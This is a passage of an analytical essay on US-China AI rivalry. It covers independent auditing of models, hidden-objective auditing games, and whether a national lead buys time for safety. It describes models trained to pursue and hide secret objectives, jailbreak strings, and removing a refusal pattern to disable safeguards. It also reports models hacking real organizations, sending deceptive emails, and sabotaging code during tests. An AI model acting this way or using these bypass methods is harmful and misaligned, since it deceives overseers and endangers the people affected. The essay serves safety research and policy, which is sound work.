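Researchers could use open Chinese models to measure part of the effect of secrecy on safety. When an American lab publishes a defense against a method of bypassing a model's safeguards, they could track how many months pass before new Chinese models resist that method. They could do the same for weaknesses that American labs fixed privately and described only later. If Chinese developers were slow to adopt even the published defenses, the cause would be a lack of effort or resources, and more exchange would help little. If they adopted those defenses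 quickly but kept repeating the failures that American labs had not disclosed, that would be the first solid evidence that secrecy between the two countries makes AI less safe.

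## What is gained when many researchers examine the same systems

Secrecy between the United States and China also limits who can look for faults in each country's AI systems. Pessimists consider this a separate harm because different examiners miss different flaws, so a larger group should find more of them. A larger group helps less if its members tend to miss the same flaws.

### How many flaws several teams find

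Suppose that each team examining a model has a probability *p* of finding any given flaw, and that the teams' results are independent, so that a flaw one team misses is no harder for the next. A flaw escapes *n* teams only if all of them miss it, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Together the teams find this share of the flaws:

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If *p* is 0.3, one team finds 30 percent of the flaws and five teams find 83 percent.

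Now suppose that 40 percent of the flaws are invisible to every team, perhaps because they all run the same tests, and that each team finds half of the rest. Each team still finds 30 percent of all flaws, so nobody could tell the difference from one team's record. But five teams together find only 58 percent, and adding more teams can never raise the total above 60 percent.

| Teams | Share found if teams are independent | Share found if teams have the same blind spot |
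|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 45% |
| 5 | 83% | 58% |
| 10 | 97% | 60% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 60% |

When five teams share a blind spot, adding a sixth team with the same blind spot raises the share of flaws found by less than one percentage point. If the sixth team also finds 30 percent of flaws, but is just as likely to find the ones the other teams can't see as any others, it adds almost 13 points.

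Teams can also do better than the formula predicts. Two independent teams that each find 30 percent of the flaws find 51 percent between them, but they would find 60 percent if they never found the same flaw. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that software teams using deliberately different methods could in principle do better than independence predicts. Chance alone is unlikely to produce so little overlap, and an experiment from the 1980s suggests that separate teams tend to overlap more than independence predicts.

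### Separate programmers, shared mistakes

Engineers who needed very reliable software had proposed having several teams write the same program separately, then running all the versions and taking a majority vote. Their reliability estimates assumed that the versions would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption.

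The researchers had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program to decide whether radar reflections justified launching an interceptor missile. They gave the students the same specification and told them not to discuss the project. After each program had passed 200 tests, the researchers ran all 27 on a million random cases and checked the answers against a 28th program that they had good reason to trust.

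Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But on 1,255 cases, two or more programs failed, when independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases.

About half of the faults Knight and Leveson found appeared in more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles would give the same result as comparing the angles, which can be false when a computer rounds its numbers. Others forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The shared faults were generally more obscure than the rest, and programmers at both universities made them. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made several of them.

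This is a reason to doubt that putting examiners in different institutions or countries will be enough to make them notice different things. Still, in every case at least 19 of the 27 programs gave the right answer, so extra programmers remained useful, although shared mistakes made them less so. A search for flaws can tolerate more shared mistakes than a majority vote can, because only one examiner needs to notice each flaw.

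The students were writing programs rather than examining someone else's, and a geometry problem has a known right answer, so the effect may not be the same size when researchers examine AI systems. But examiners can't assume their mistakes are independent. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify that assumption for software that must almost never fail, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak.

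### Rival approaches in science

Philosophers of science have studied the related problem of how a research community should divide itself among competing approaches. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Philip Kitcher argued that a community may need some members to work on an approach they think is less promising, and that ambition can get them to do it.

Suppose ten researchers can choose between an approach with a 60 percent chance of success and an unrelated one with a 30 percent chance, and that extra people don't change those odds. If all ten choose the better approach, the community has a 60 percent chance of solving the problem. But if only one person on a successful approach gets the credit, each of the ten has a 6 percent chance of getting it, while the first to switch to the other approach would have a 30 percent chance. People keep switching until seven work on the first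 approach and three on the second, which raises the chance that at least one approach works to 72 percent.

A Chinese lab that wants to outdo OpenAI might do best by trying something OpenAI has neglected. This helps alignment only if labs get credit for solving it. In a race, the largest rewards are for capability, and both sides are likely to concentrate on whichever way of building models is currently ahead.

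Lu Hong and Scott Page argued in 2004 that a varied group of problem solvers can outperform a group of the best individuals. In their simulation, solvers looked for the highest of 2,000 random values arranged in a circle. Each solver had its own set of three step lengths and moved whenever a step led to a higher value. In a team, each member started where the previous one got stuck. Ten solvers picked at random usually reached a higher value than the ten who did best alone, because the best solvers were similar and got stuck in the same places.

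The mathematician Abigail Thompson criticized this work in 2014. She showed that the assumptions of a theorem Hong and Page had offered alongside their simulation come close to containing its conclusion. The theorem's "best" team consists of copies of a single solver, while its assumptions guarantee that someone in the varied pool can always improve on any answer except the best one. Thompson also thought the simulation showed the value of randomness rather than diversity. In 2019, Daniel Singer defended the view that the simulation shows the value of diversity. But that same year, Singer, Patrick Grim and others reported that the best individuals outperform a random team when problems are less random, so that skill at one problem carries over to the next.

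Finding flaws in an AI model takes transferable skill, so a random crowd should not replace expert examiners. Hong and Page's result still supports a narrower claim. Once a group of experts is stuck, another expert who gets stuck at different points is more useful than a slightly better one who thinks as they do.

The finding most favorable to a divided world comes from Kevin Zollman (2007, 2010), who modeled scientists choosing between two treatments, one slightly better than the other. Each scientist uses the treatment they currently think is better and learns from their own results and their contacts' results. When everyone sees all the results, a run of bad luck can turn the whole community against the better treatment, and then nobody tests it again. When each scientist sees results from only a few others, somebody usually keeps testing it long enough for the community to learn that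 it is better. Zollman's example is the theory that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which researchers largely dropped after a discouraging study in 1954. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s.

In 2017, Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor found that limiting communication makes a group more reliable only where learning is hard, with few researchers, little data and treatments that are almost equally good. Elsewhere, groups that communicated freely were about as reliable and much faster. Alignment partly fits the hard case, since evidence about how very capable systems fail is scarce, but thousands of people now work on it. The scientists in Zollman's model are also never completely cut off from one another, so good results spread slowly but eventually reach everyone. Two communities that shared nothing could disagree forever, with one of them wrong.

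### Searching a model for a hidden objective

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes the closest thing to a direct test of how separate teams examine an AI system. Researchers at Anthropic gave a model the secret aim of exploiting errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. The errors were fictional, such as a supposed tendency to score recipes higher if they contain chocolate, even where it makes no sense. The researchers trained the model on invented documents describing 52 of these errors, then trained it further to exploit them and to hide that it was doing so.

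Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. Three could inspect its weights and search its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers through an API, and it failed. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, cite the game as evidence that an auditor's access determines what they can find.

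The game is evidence that greater access helps, but only one team had less access, and that team may have been less skilled or less lucky. The game also provides little evidence about the value of having more teams. Any one of the three teams with full access would have been enough, and the other two were useful only as backups. Giving the fourth team the weights would probably have helped more than adding a fifth team with an API.

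Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested different methods on a larger scale in *AuditBench*. They built 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviors that it would not admit to, and had an AI agent question each one. A run succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 30.9 percent when it could also read summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool.

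On average, then, Petri's summaries were no help. But the two methods found different things:

| Planted behavior | Runs that found it with chat alone | Runs that found it with Petri's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Animal welfare | 60 of 64 | 37 of 64 |
| Deferring to users | 17 of 64 | 41 of 64 |

Suppose an auditor can make only two runs on each model, and the runs are independent. Across these two behaviors, two chat runs would succeed 73 percent of the time. One run of each kind would succeed about 85 percent of the time, as would two Petri runs. Using both methods therefore works about as well as using the better one twice, and the auditor doesn't need to know beforehand which is better. Sheshadri and colleagues singled out these behaviors for their contrast, so the usual gain is probably smaller.

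More examiners also produce more false alarms. A successful run in this experiment could include one correct guess and nine wrong ones, so five such auditors would give a developer 50 leads to check.

Seeing inside the models helped the agent less than it had helped the human teams. The agent's best tool, which raised its success rate to 58 percent, generated many varied openings and let the model continue them as plain text. This may be partly because seeing inside them matters for some flaws and not others. Goyal and colleagues trained small networks to carry out three kinds of audit while varying the auditor's access, data and computing power.

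- For measuring whether a model treats two groups differently, data and computing power mattered more than access.
- For catching a developer that passes off a model's answer to one question as its answer to another, access was decisive.
- For detecting lies by language models, the first step inside the model brought most of the benefit.

Many outside researchers with modest access can substitute for deep access when the developer is honest and the question is statistical, but they do so poorly when the developer may be cheating, which is the case that worries governments most.

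### Rival companies testing each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic, though fierce competitors, each ran safety tests on the other's released models, with some outer safeguards relaxed. OpenAI (2025) found that Anthropic's Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in a test for made-up answers. It also found that they were less resistant than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic found that GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were too willing to help with misuse. According to Techzine (2025), the models gave detailed instructions for synthesizing drugs and making biological weapons.

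It is hard to judge how much of this was new to the company being tested. OpenAI wrote that the weak areas Anthropic had identified "generally align with our own active research priorities", which suggests that the two companies were examining many of the same problems. Some of Anthropic's tests covered subjects OpenAI had not concentrated on, such as whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior", though OpenAI describes those results mostly as reassurance. Heise's *Jailbreak or drug lab?* reported that Anthropic said it had learned about the limits of its own models, though both companies had reasons to praise the exercise.

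Tests designed for one developer's models don't always work as well on another's. In one test of Claude models, OpenAI reused conversations that its testers had written to make OpenAI's own models fail. The Claude models did well, as OpenAI had expected, because the conversations targeted the weaknesses of different models. Outside researchers may therefore find more problems if they can adapt their tests to the model they are examining.

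The relationship was fragile. Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools the same month the results came out, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. Anthropic alleged that OpenAI's programmers had broken its terms by using Claude while building new GPT models. Both companies said the dispute was unrelated to the tests.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic tried to formalize their arrangement for testing each other's models. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported the talks, and a Chinese summary, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the proposed terms. The agreement would have been legally binding and would have given each company API access to the other's commercial models but not to unreleased ones. Each would have promised not to keep any of the other's data.

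*OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) relays a report that the companies reached the contract stage and then dropped the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan suggests two possible obstacles. A tester who can question a model at length can also distill it, and a company that releases a model after a rival has warned it in writing creates evidence for anyone who later sues. The second problem would disappear if a law required every company to accept such tests, because no company could avoid written warnings by opting out.

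Even a signed deal would not have covered the models that caused the most trouble in 2026. The OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so Anthropic's testers would not have seen it.

### Outside evaluators and what they may see

Independent evaluators have no product to protect and sometimes get earlier access. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported 19 attempts by models to compromise real people and organizations during its tests. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) attributes 17 of these to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The models invented GitHub identities, sent deceptive emails and tried to slip malicious code into a public project. One of the institute's researchers also worked with people at Anthropic and elsewhere on *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch,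 Hughes and colleagues, 2026), which documents frontier models sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

But *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes these examiners' access as mostly limited to questions and answers, at the developer's discretion, with access to weights, source code and training data rare. According to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026), competition makes this worse because companies reveal less about their models to protect their advantage.

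After the Hugging Face breach, for example, the only outside investigation was by three researchers from the testing nonprofit METR, who worked in OpenAI's offices for six days. Goyal and colleagues report that they had seven questions agreed in advance, that they could not query the main model involved, and that OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. METR took no payment but used roughly $400,000 worth of free API credits, and its investigation did not cover OpenAI's earlier incidents or planned repairs (METR, 2026).

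Very few such evaluators exist, and the same ones also examine everybody's models. The UK institute tested both companies' models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists partnerships on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Claude Opus 5.5 in September. If METR and the institute both tend to miss the same kind of flaw, that flaw could remain in every leading American model.

Adding evaluators also adds a risk that the detection formula leaves out, since the tests themselves can go wrong. At Irregular, a testing firm that works with OpenAI, models that had internet access by mistake broke into a real website because it had the same name as the fictional company in the exercise. Axios reports that the UK institute had deliberately given its models internet access and is now building stricter controls. Every additional team that runs such tests needs controls at least as good.

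### What open weights allow

Researchers can examine an open-weight model without a contract or invitation from its developer. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open models to calculate strings of text that, when added to a harmful request, made a model comply. Many of the same strings also worked on closed systems such as ChatGPT. In 2024 Andy Arditi and colleagues examined 13 open models, including some from Alibaba's Qwen family, and found that refusal depended largely on a single pattern of internal activity. When they removed the pattern, the models stopped refusing. Every developer that relies on trained refusals needs to know this, but the finding also shows others how to disable them.

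Open weights also let outsiders check each other's methods. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt Anthropic's model with the hidden objective on Meta's Llama 3.3 and published it along with its training data. Two questioning tricks that had exposed the original model's objective in 1.2 and 11.4 percent of attempts almost never worked on the copy. People who had read only about the original model might have relied too much on those tricks.

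The *AuditBench* models are based on Llama and Qwen, so both American and Chinese open weights contribute to research on finding hidden behavior. The agent's most successful tool had the target model continue raw text with no chat format. Commercial services often don't allow this, but anyone with the weights can do it.

Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House technology adviser, said that losing access to Chinese models would be a "big problem for doing research" (Axios, *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*, 2026). But open models can't replace closed ones in all research, because a flaw peculiar to Claude's training won't appear in Qwen, and the best open models are a few months behind the frontier.

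### What great-power rivalry changes

Rivalry between the United States and China reduces the number of researchers who can examine a system, but it may also keep the two countries' researchers from all thinking alike. The earlier arithmetic gives a rough comparison of these effects. Suppose six American teams and four Chinese teams could examine an American model. Each team has a blind spot covering 40 percent of the flaws and finds half of the rest. Teams from the same country share a blind spot, and the two countries' blind spots may be identical or may overlap by half.

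| Who examines the model | Identical blind spots | Half-overlapping blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Six American teams | 59% of flaws found | 59% |
| Six American and four Chinese teams | 60% | 78% |

Shutting out the Chinese teams lowers the result by 19 points if the two communities have different habits, but by almost nothing if their habits are the same. Rivalry helps to preserve a separate tradition, but that tradition is worthless for this purpose unless its members can examine the system, and rivalry also keeps them out. Closer contact would have a drawback if it led everyone to adopt the same tests, but even complete uniformity would leave the result no worse than exclusion does.

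China's best-known labs publish their models' weights and the leading American labs mostly don't, so the loss of scrutiny by many researchers mainly affects American models, which are probably the most capable in the world.

Examiners also have to report the flaws they find for the developer to benefit. Since 2021, Chinese rules have required companies to tell the industry ministry about security flaws in their products within two days, and the US government has a formal process for deciding which software flaws to disclose and which to keep for intelligence use. A government that learned how to make a rival's model misbehave might also keep the method secret. In the example with different habits, if half of the flaws that only Chinese teams found never reached the American developer, the share it learned about would fall from 78 to 69 percent, which is still ten points higher than without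 the Chinese teams.

The usual argument against wider access is the risk of theft, and it has some merit. Goyal and colleagues note that people can use an API alone to distill a model, extract some of its training data or develop jailbreaks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported in April that the three American rivals were sharing information to detect Chinese distillation attempts.

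The detection formula also applies to leaks. If each team with a copy of an unreleased model has a 1 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak is 10 percent with ten teams and 18 percent with 20. In the first example, going from ten to 20 independent teams finds less than 3 percent more of the flaws, so at some point the added risk of a leak outweighs what another team would find. For an unreleased model, this favors a few examiners chosen because they work differently. The evaluators Anthropic has promised to place inside the company reduce the chance of theft, but there will be few of them. The risk of theft is a much weaker argument against adding teams when a model is already on sale, because would-be thieves can already query it, and the argument doesn't apply when the weights are published.

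A more damaging objection is that researchers everywhere already use the same methods. Labs in both countries build similar models, train them with variants of RLHF and read the same papers. The students in Virginia and California made the same mistakes without ever having met, apparently because parts of the problem were hard for everybody.

AI may be making examiners more alike. Every run in the *AuditBench* experiment used the same investigator, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. If auditors in Beijing and London both use one company's model to question systems, they will be less independent than their separate locations suggest. Programmers face the same problem now that cheap AI-written code has revived interest in writing many versions of a program, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports. Common standards could also narrow the range of tests. Google, OpenAI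 and Anthropic plan to launch a safety standards body by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. It could raise the minimum everyone tests for while giving them less reason to test for anything else.

The countries do differ in some ways. China emphasizes political content, while the United States emphasizes weapons and loss of control. It is not known whether this leads their examiners to find different flaws, but it could be measured. The *AuditBench* models are public, so teams in both countries could search similar models with many more planted flaws. If there were 100 flaws and two independent teams each found 30, about nine should be found by both. If both teams had the blind spot from the earlier example, the overlap should be about 15.

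Domestic researchers can also add variety. In 2023 researchers at Brown University used Google Translate to put harmful requests into languages such as Zulu, and GPT-4 answered many that it would have refused in English. English-speaking testers had rarely tested these languages. A government that wanted more varied examiners could get some of the benefit at home by funding unusual methods instead of more teams that run the standard ones.

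More researchers could examine the same systems if they could send tests to countries whose models they can't access. A Chinese team could send its questions to the UK institute, which would run them on an American model and return a summary of the failures, with anything dangerous removed. The Chinese team would have no direct access to the model, so it would have little to distill. But it also couldn't follow up on an odd answer, and a developer that saw the questions could train its next model to pass them.

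## Whether a national lead buys time for safety

One proposed answer to the dangers of a close AI race is for one country to get far enough ahead that it has time to work on safety. Dario Amodei is the best-known defender of this idea. In a 2025 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk, he said that if the United States were two years ahead, "maybe we can spend six months" making its systems safe and still be in front. He added that the plan might be futile.

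The argument needs four premises:

1. When two countries are level, neither can spare time for safety.
2. A country with a large lead can slow down and stay ahead.
3. It will actually slow down.
4. Its rival cannot catch up, or steal its way level, in the meantime.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, sets a target of a 12-to-24-month lead. To reach it, Anthropic wants tighter chip controls, action against distillation and government help in selling American AI abroad. Anthropic would profit from all three, because they would weaken cheaper competitors such as Moonshot and bring American companies more customers. That is a good reason to check the paper's argument against evidence from other sources, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

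### How much time a level race leaves

Amodei told ChinaTalk that opponents of American AI laws were "absolutely correct" to warn that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. A smaller lead would also limit safety in Armstrong's model, where the leader's safety can be no higher than its lead divided by the enmity between competitors.

The claim is too strong if taken literally, because a close rival mainly rules out a long delay. Tests and disclosure take so little time that even evenly matched rivals can do both, and OpenAI held back some of its training a month after Kimi K3 came out.

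Even a long lead over China gives an American lab no time to spare if its closest rival is another American lab. Amodei argues that one law can bind every American company, whereas no law binds both countries. His 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes a law under which outside testers would examine the most powerful models for four kinds of danger and the government could block a release. Without a law of this kind, a national lead does little for safety, yet many of the politicians keenest on beating China oppose such a law.

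Anthropic also thinks it matters who is ahead, because Chinese labs take less care. It reports that only three of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. In a CAISI test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures measure disclosure and resistance to misuse more than alignment. If a shortage of chips is part of the reason Chinese labs do worse on these measures, a wider American lead would make Chinese models less safe as well as less capable.

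### What a pause costs

Suppose the United States is 12 months ahead, meaning China would need 12 months at its present speed to match today's best American models. If every American lab pauses for seven months and China keeps that speed, the lead shrinks to five months. More generally, a pause of *P* months shrinks a lead of *L* months to *L* − *vP*, where *v* is the rival's speed during the pause divided by its speed before.

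| During a seven-month American pause | What remains of a 12-month lead |
|---|---|
| China continues at the same speed | 5 months |
| Chip controls halve China's speed | 8.5 months |
| China works 50 percent faster | 1.5 months |
| China doubles its speed | None; China is 2 months ahead |
| Distillation closes half the gap at the start | None; China is 1 month ahead |
| China steals the best American model after three months | None; China is 4 months ahead |

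The last row assumes that China can build on a stolen model as fast as on one it trained itself. A thief with few chips would run fewer copies and take longer to train a successor, so chip controls also limit the damage from theft.

AI that speeds up AI research makes a lead less secure. Suppose China is 12 months behind when the US begins a seven-month pause, and any lab's progress doubles once its models come within eight months of today's American frontier. China reaches that point after four months, makes six months of progress in the remaining three, and finishes two months behind instead of five. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) considers fully automated research that compresses a decade of AI development into a year. A rival that reached that speed during a pause would erase a 12-month lead in about five weeks. A leader close to fully automating research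 will therefore be very reluctant to pause.

These figures are awkward for Amodei, who now sees great value in an extra year or two of alignment work. If both sides otherwise moved at the same speed, stopping for that long would use up the entire lead Anthropic hopes for. Working at half speed for two years, which is closer to what he means by pacing, would shorten the lead by 12 months. In 2025 he suggested using a quarter of the lead, which would be less than eight weeks of the actual seven-month lead.

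How a country gets its lead also matters. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a country can either speed up its own work or hold back its adversary, and that the more it speeds up, the less time it has to be careful. If American labs work 50 percent faster for a year, they add six months to their lead but are also six months closer to whatever is dangerous. A six-month pause then returns the lead and the schedule to where they would have been anyway. The only gain is that researchers spend those six months studying a more advanced model. Slowing the rival, by contrast, widens the lead without bringing the danger closer.

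### What chip controls have done

The United States tries to slow China's AI development mainly through export controls. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them on October 7, 2022. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates*, Chris McGuire explained that the Biden administration did this because it expected AI to improve very quickly and the developers with the most computing power to build the best models. Anthropic adds that labs need chips to run the experiments that lead to more efficient methods, so a country short of chips will also be slower to learn how to use fewer of them.

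The US government has applied the policy inconsistently. In 2023 it closed a gap that had let Nvidia sell China a slightly modified chip. It loosened the rules in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial for certain chips with case-by-case review. One condition, according to the Federal Register, capped a product's shipments to China at half of its American sales. In November the government tightened the rules again and restricted renting advanced chips in third countries.

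The controls have made computing power scarcer in China. ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026) quotes Tencent as saying that the November rule "sets everyone back in China". Tencent's president expected delays in training the company's next models.

It is much harder to tell whether the controls have widened the lead in models. CAISI's estimate of the gap this spring was close to the average since 2023, so the lead has not obviously widened after four years of controls. China might have caught up without them, but nobody can observe that. Money also helps explain the lead. Kyle Chan told Congress that Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, while the four largest American cloud companies plan to spend $650 billion this year. Chinese labs could not have matched that spending even with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips.

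Chinese companies have obtained plenty of restricted computing power anyway. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly by remotely using Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. Some of their evidence comes from trade statistics. China reports importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan reports shipping to China, because China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it went first. Many of these servers are ordinary and legal, but those linked to Malaysia and Indonesia average $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests they are AI servers.

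Very roughly, 1.5 gigawatts would run 700,000 to a million chips. Amodei accepted in 2025 that smugglers would get tens of thousands of chips to a company like DeepSeek, but he thought the controls could keep such a company from getting a million. If the estimate is right, China as a whole has come close to a million.

The November rule could matter more than earlier ones because rented chips abroad could supply about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027, according to an Institute for Progress think tank estimate cited by ABC News. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may still build data centers inside the United States and use them from abroad. Rented chips are better for safety than smuggled ones because, as Amodei noted, the United States can cut off access to them instantly. A government that wanted both countries to slow down might therefore prefer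 Chinese labs to depend on rented chips. The new rule gives up some of that leverage to widen the US lead now.

### Whether leaders spend their lead

Developers have used a lead for safety in a few cases. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, when it had little competition, and spent more than six months testing and adjusting it before release. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos Preview model, which is unusually good at finding security flaws, only to selected partners. According to Anthropic, the model helped the makers of Firefox fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If it takes a year for any hostile user to get such a model, defenders have a year to fix flaws, even if the leader's research never slows down.

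The Manhattan Project is a less encouraging precedent. It began as a race against Germany. By late 1944 American intelligence had learned that the Germans were nowhere near a bomb, yet the project went on at full speed, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have left because of the news. The war with Japan had given the project another purpose. A country well ahead in AI could also use its lead for something other than safety, such as building better weapons or gaining a larger share of the world market.

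Anthropic's favorable scenario for 2028 includes no slowdown. In it, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead "and the lead is growing", while American labs continue to release models with sudden jumps in ability. Democracies use the lead to set rules and norms, which could include safety rules. But if the lead keeps growing, the labs are using little of it to slow down for safety.

Amodei's call for slower development and the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic came after the summer's accidents. A lead over China may have made the pauses easier to accept, but fear seems to have caused them. In Gan's model, one lab's restraint removes only a fraction of the danger.

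### Could the United States slow down alone?

*America First*, an essay written after the release of Kimi K3, suggests that the United States might be able to slow the whole frontier without a treaty. If Chinese labs advance largely by distilling public American models, they will slow down when those models stop improving. They may be racing to keep up without being able to take the lead. CNAS (2026), a security think tank, agrees that distillation gives Chinese developers larger and faster gains than they could make on their own, and notes that once one lab has copied an ability, others can copy it from that lab.

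If half of China's progress depends on new American models, a seven-month American pause would shrink the American lead by 3.5 months, and a seven-month lead would run out after a 14-month pause. If the share is only a tenth, the same lead would last less than eight months.

Nobody knows the real share. *America First* calls its own case speculation and asks for someone to measure it. The essay also acknowledges that American labs have adopted several important techniques from Chinese labs, so Chinese progress would not stop during a pause. The share might also fall then, because a lab with nothing new to copy has more reason to do its own research.

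The essay suggests that American labs could slow their public releases more than their internal progress. That would protect the lead but lose much of the safety benefit, since the OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased. Anthropic's pause in releases may show roughly how much Chinese labs depend on American models. If they rely heavily on Anthropic's newest models, their progress should slow in 2027, although they could turn to OpenAI's instead.

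### How a lead looks from Beijing

In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself make another feel threatened, the other responds, and both end up less secure. Amodei writes that a nation three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing an army of World War II Marines. That is an argument for getting ahead, but it is also a reason China might see such a large American lead as a mortal threat and refuse to tolerate it.

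So far China's clearest response has been to make more chips at home. Experts quoted in the state media report *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (Global Times, 2026) expect American pressure to speed this up. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* makes a similar case and recalls that Amodei himself warned in 2017 that a race with China could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes".

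Anthropic replies that Beijing was investing heavily in chips years before the controls. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* lends this some support, finding that allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip does not appear to have altered China's push for homemade ones. If China will pursue its own chips whatever Washington does, the controls provoke China less than their critics fear. A crash program to reach AGI would be a far more dangerous response, but Beijing has not pooled the country's computing power for one.

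The Cairo Review essay also claims that the controls block international cooperation on safety. The controls have strained that cooperation, but they did not prevent the official talks of September 2026.

Taiwan is a greater worry because it makes the most advanced AI chips. According to the essay, if Beijing believed that American companies were close to AGI and needed Taiwanese chips to get there, it might move against the island when it otherwise would not. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* also concludes that a race makes a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

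### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues expect a threatened rival to attack the AI project itself. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that built superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, would have its rivals at its mercy, and if it lost control of the AI, everyone would be in danger. Rivals could therefore respond to an attempt to build it with covert cyberattacks that spoil the training or, in the extreme case, with strikes on data centers.

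They think this threat already exists and that governments should make it more stable. They recommend clear steps of escalation, data centers built far from cities, and enough openness for rivals to see what is going on inside them. They reject an American "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence because satellites could easily spot it and China would respond before it was finished.

If a rival would attack to prevent an overwhelming lead, no country can safely build one. The threat of attack might improve safety by stopping a reckless project. But the rival could also attack a careful project, since an outsider cannot easily tell a pause for safety work from a secret final sprint. A leader that pauses just short of a decisive breakthrough also gives its rival more time to strike. Letting the rival verify the pause would help with both problems. Using a lead to buy time for safety therefore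 depends on the same inspections as a joint slowdown.

But MAIM is less certain than nuclear retaliation. The saboteur has to notice the project in time, do lasting damage to software that is easy to copy, and avoid starting a war. Even a much stronger state may decide that an attack is too risky. Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. It never did, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

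### The Manhattan Trap

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that the usual reasons for racing to superintelligence are reasons against it. People who want to race assume that the first country to build it will gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions and ask what China would then do about an American project.

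If China can steal American research on superintelligence, it keeps pace and the United States loses its lead. If it can't, it has reason to attack before the American project is finished. China might hold off if it thought it could win the race itself, but a race that close would leave no time for safety. The United States probably could not hide such a large project. If China did not understand what superintelligence meant, it would not be racing in the first place.

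The same assumptions make it harder to keep control of the system. One country can gain a decisive advantage only if capability rises very fast near the end, because otherwise rivals would keep up. Control methods would then have to work on systems far more powerful than any researchers had tested. Even if they worked, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's democracy as well as its enemies.

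Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma, in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will too is greater than one in nine.

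That result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for racing while the rival holds back. Someone who trusts a lone leader to use its lead for safety would choose a higher number, so the model does little to settle the disagreement over whether to race. At 8, the state would need a one in three chance that its rival will hold back before doing so itself. Above 10, it would race even against a rival that was certain to hold back, and the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma after all.

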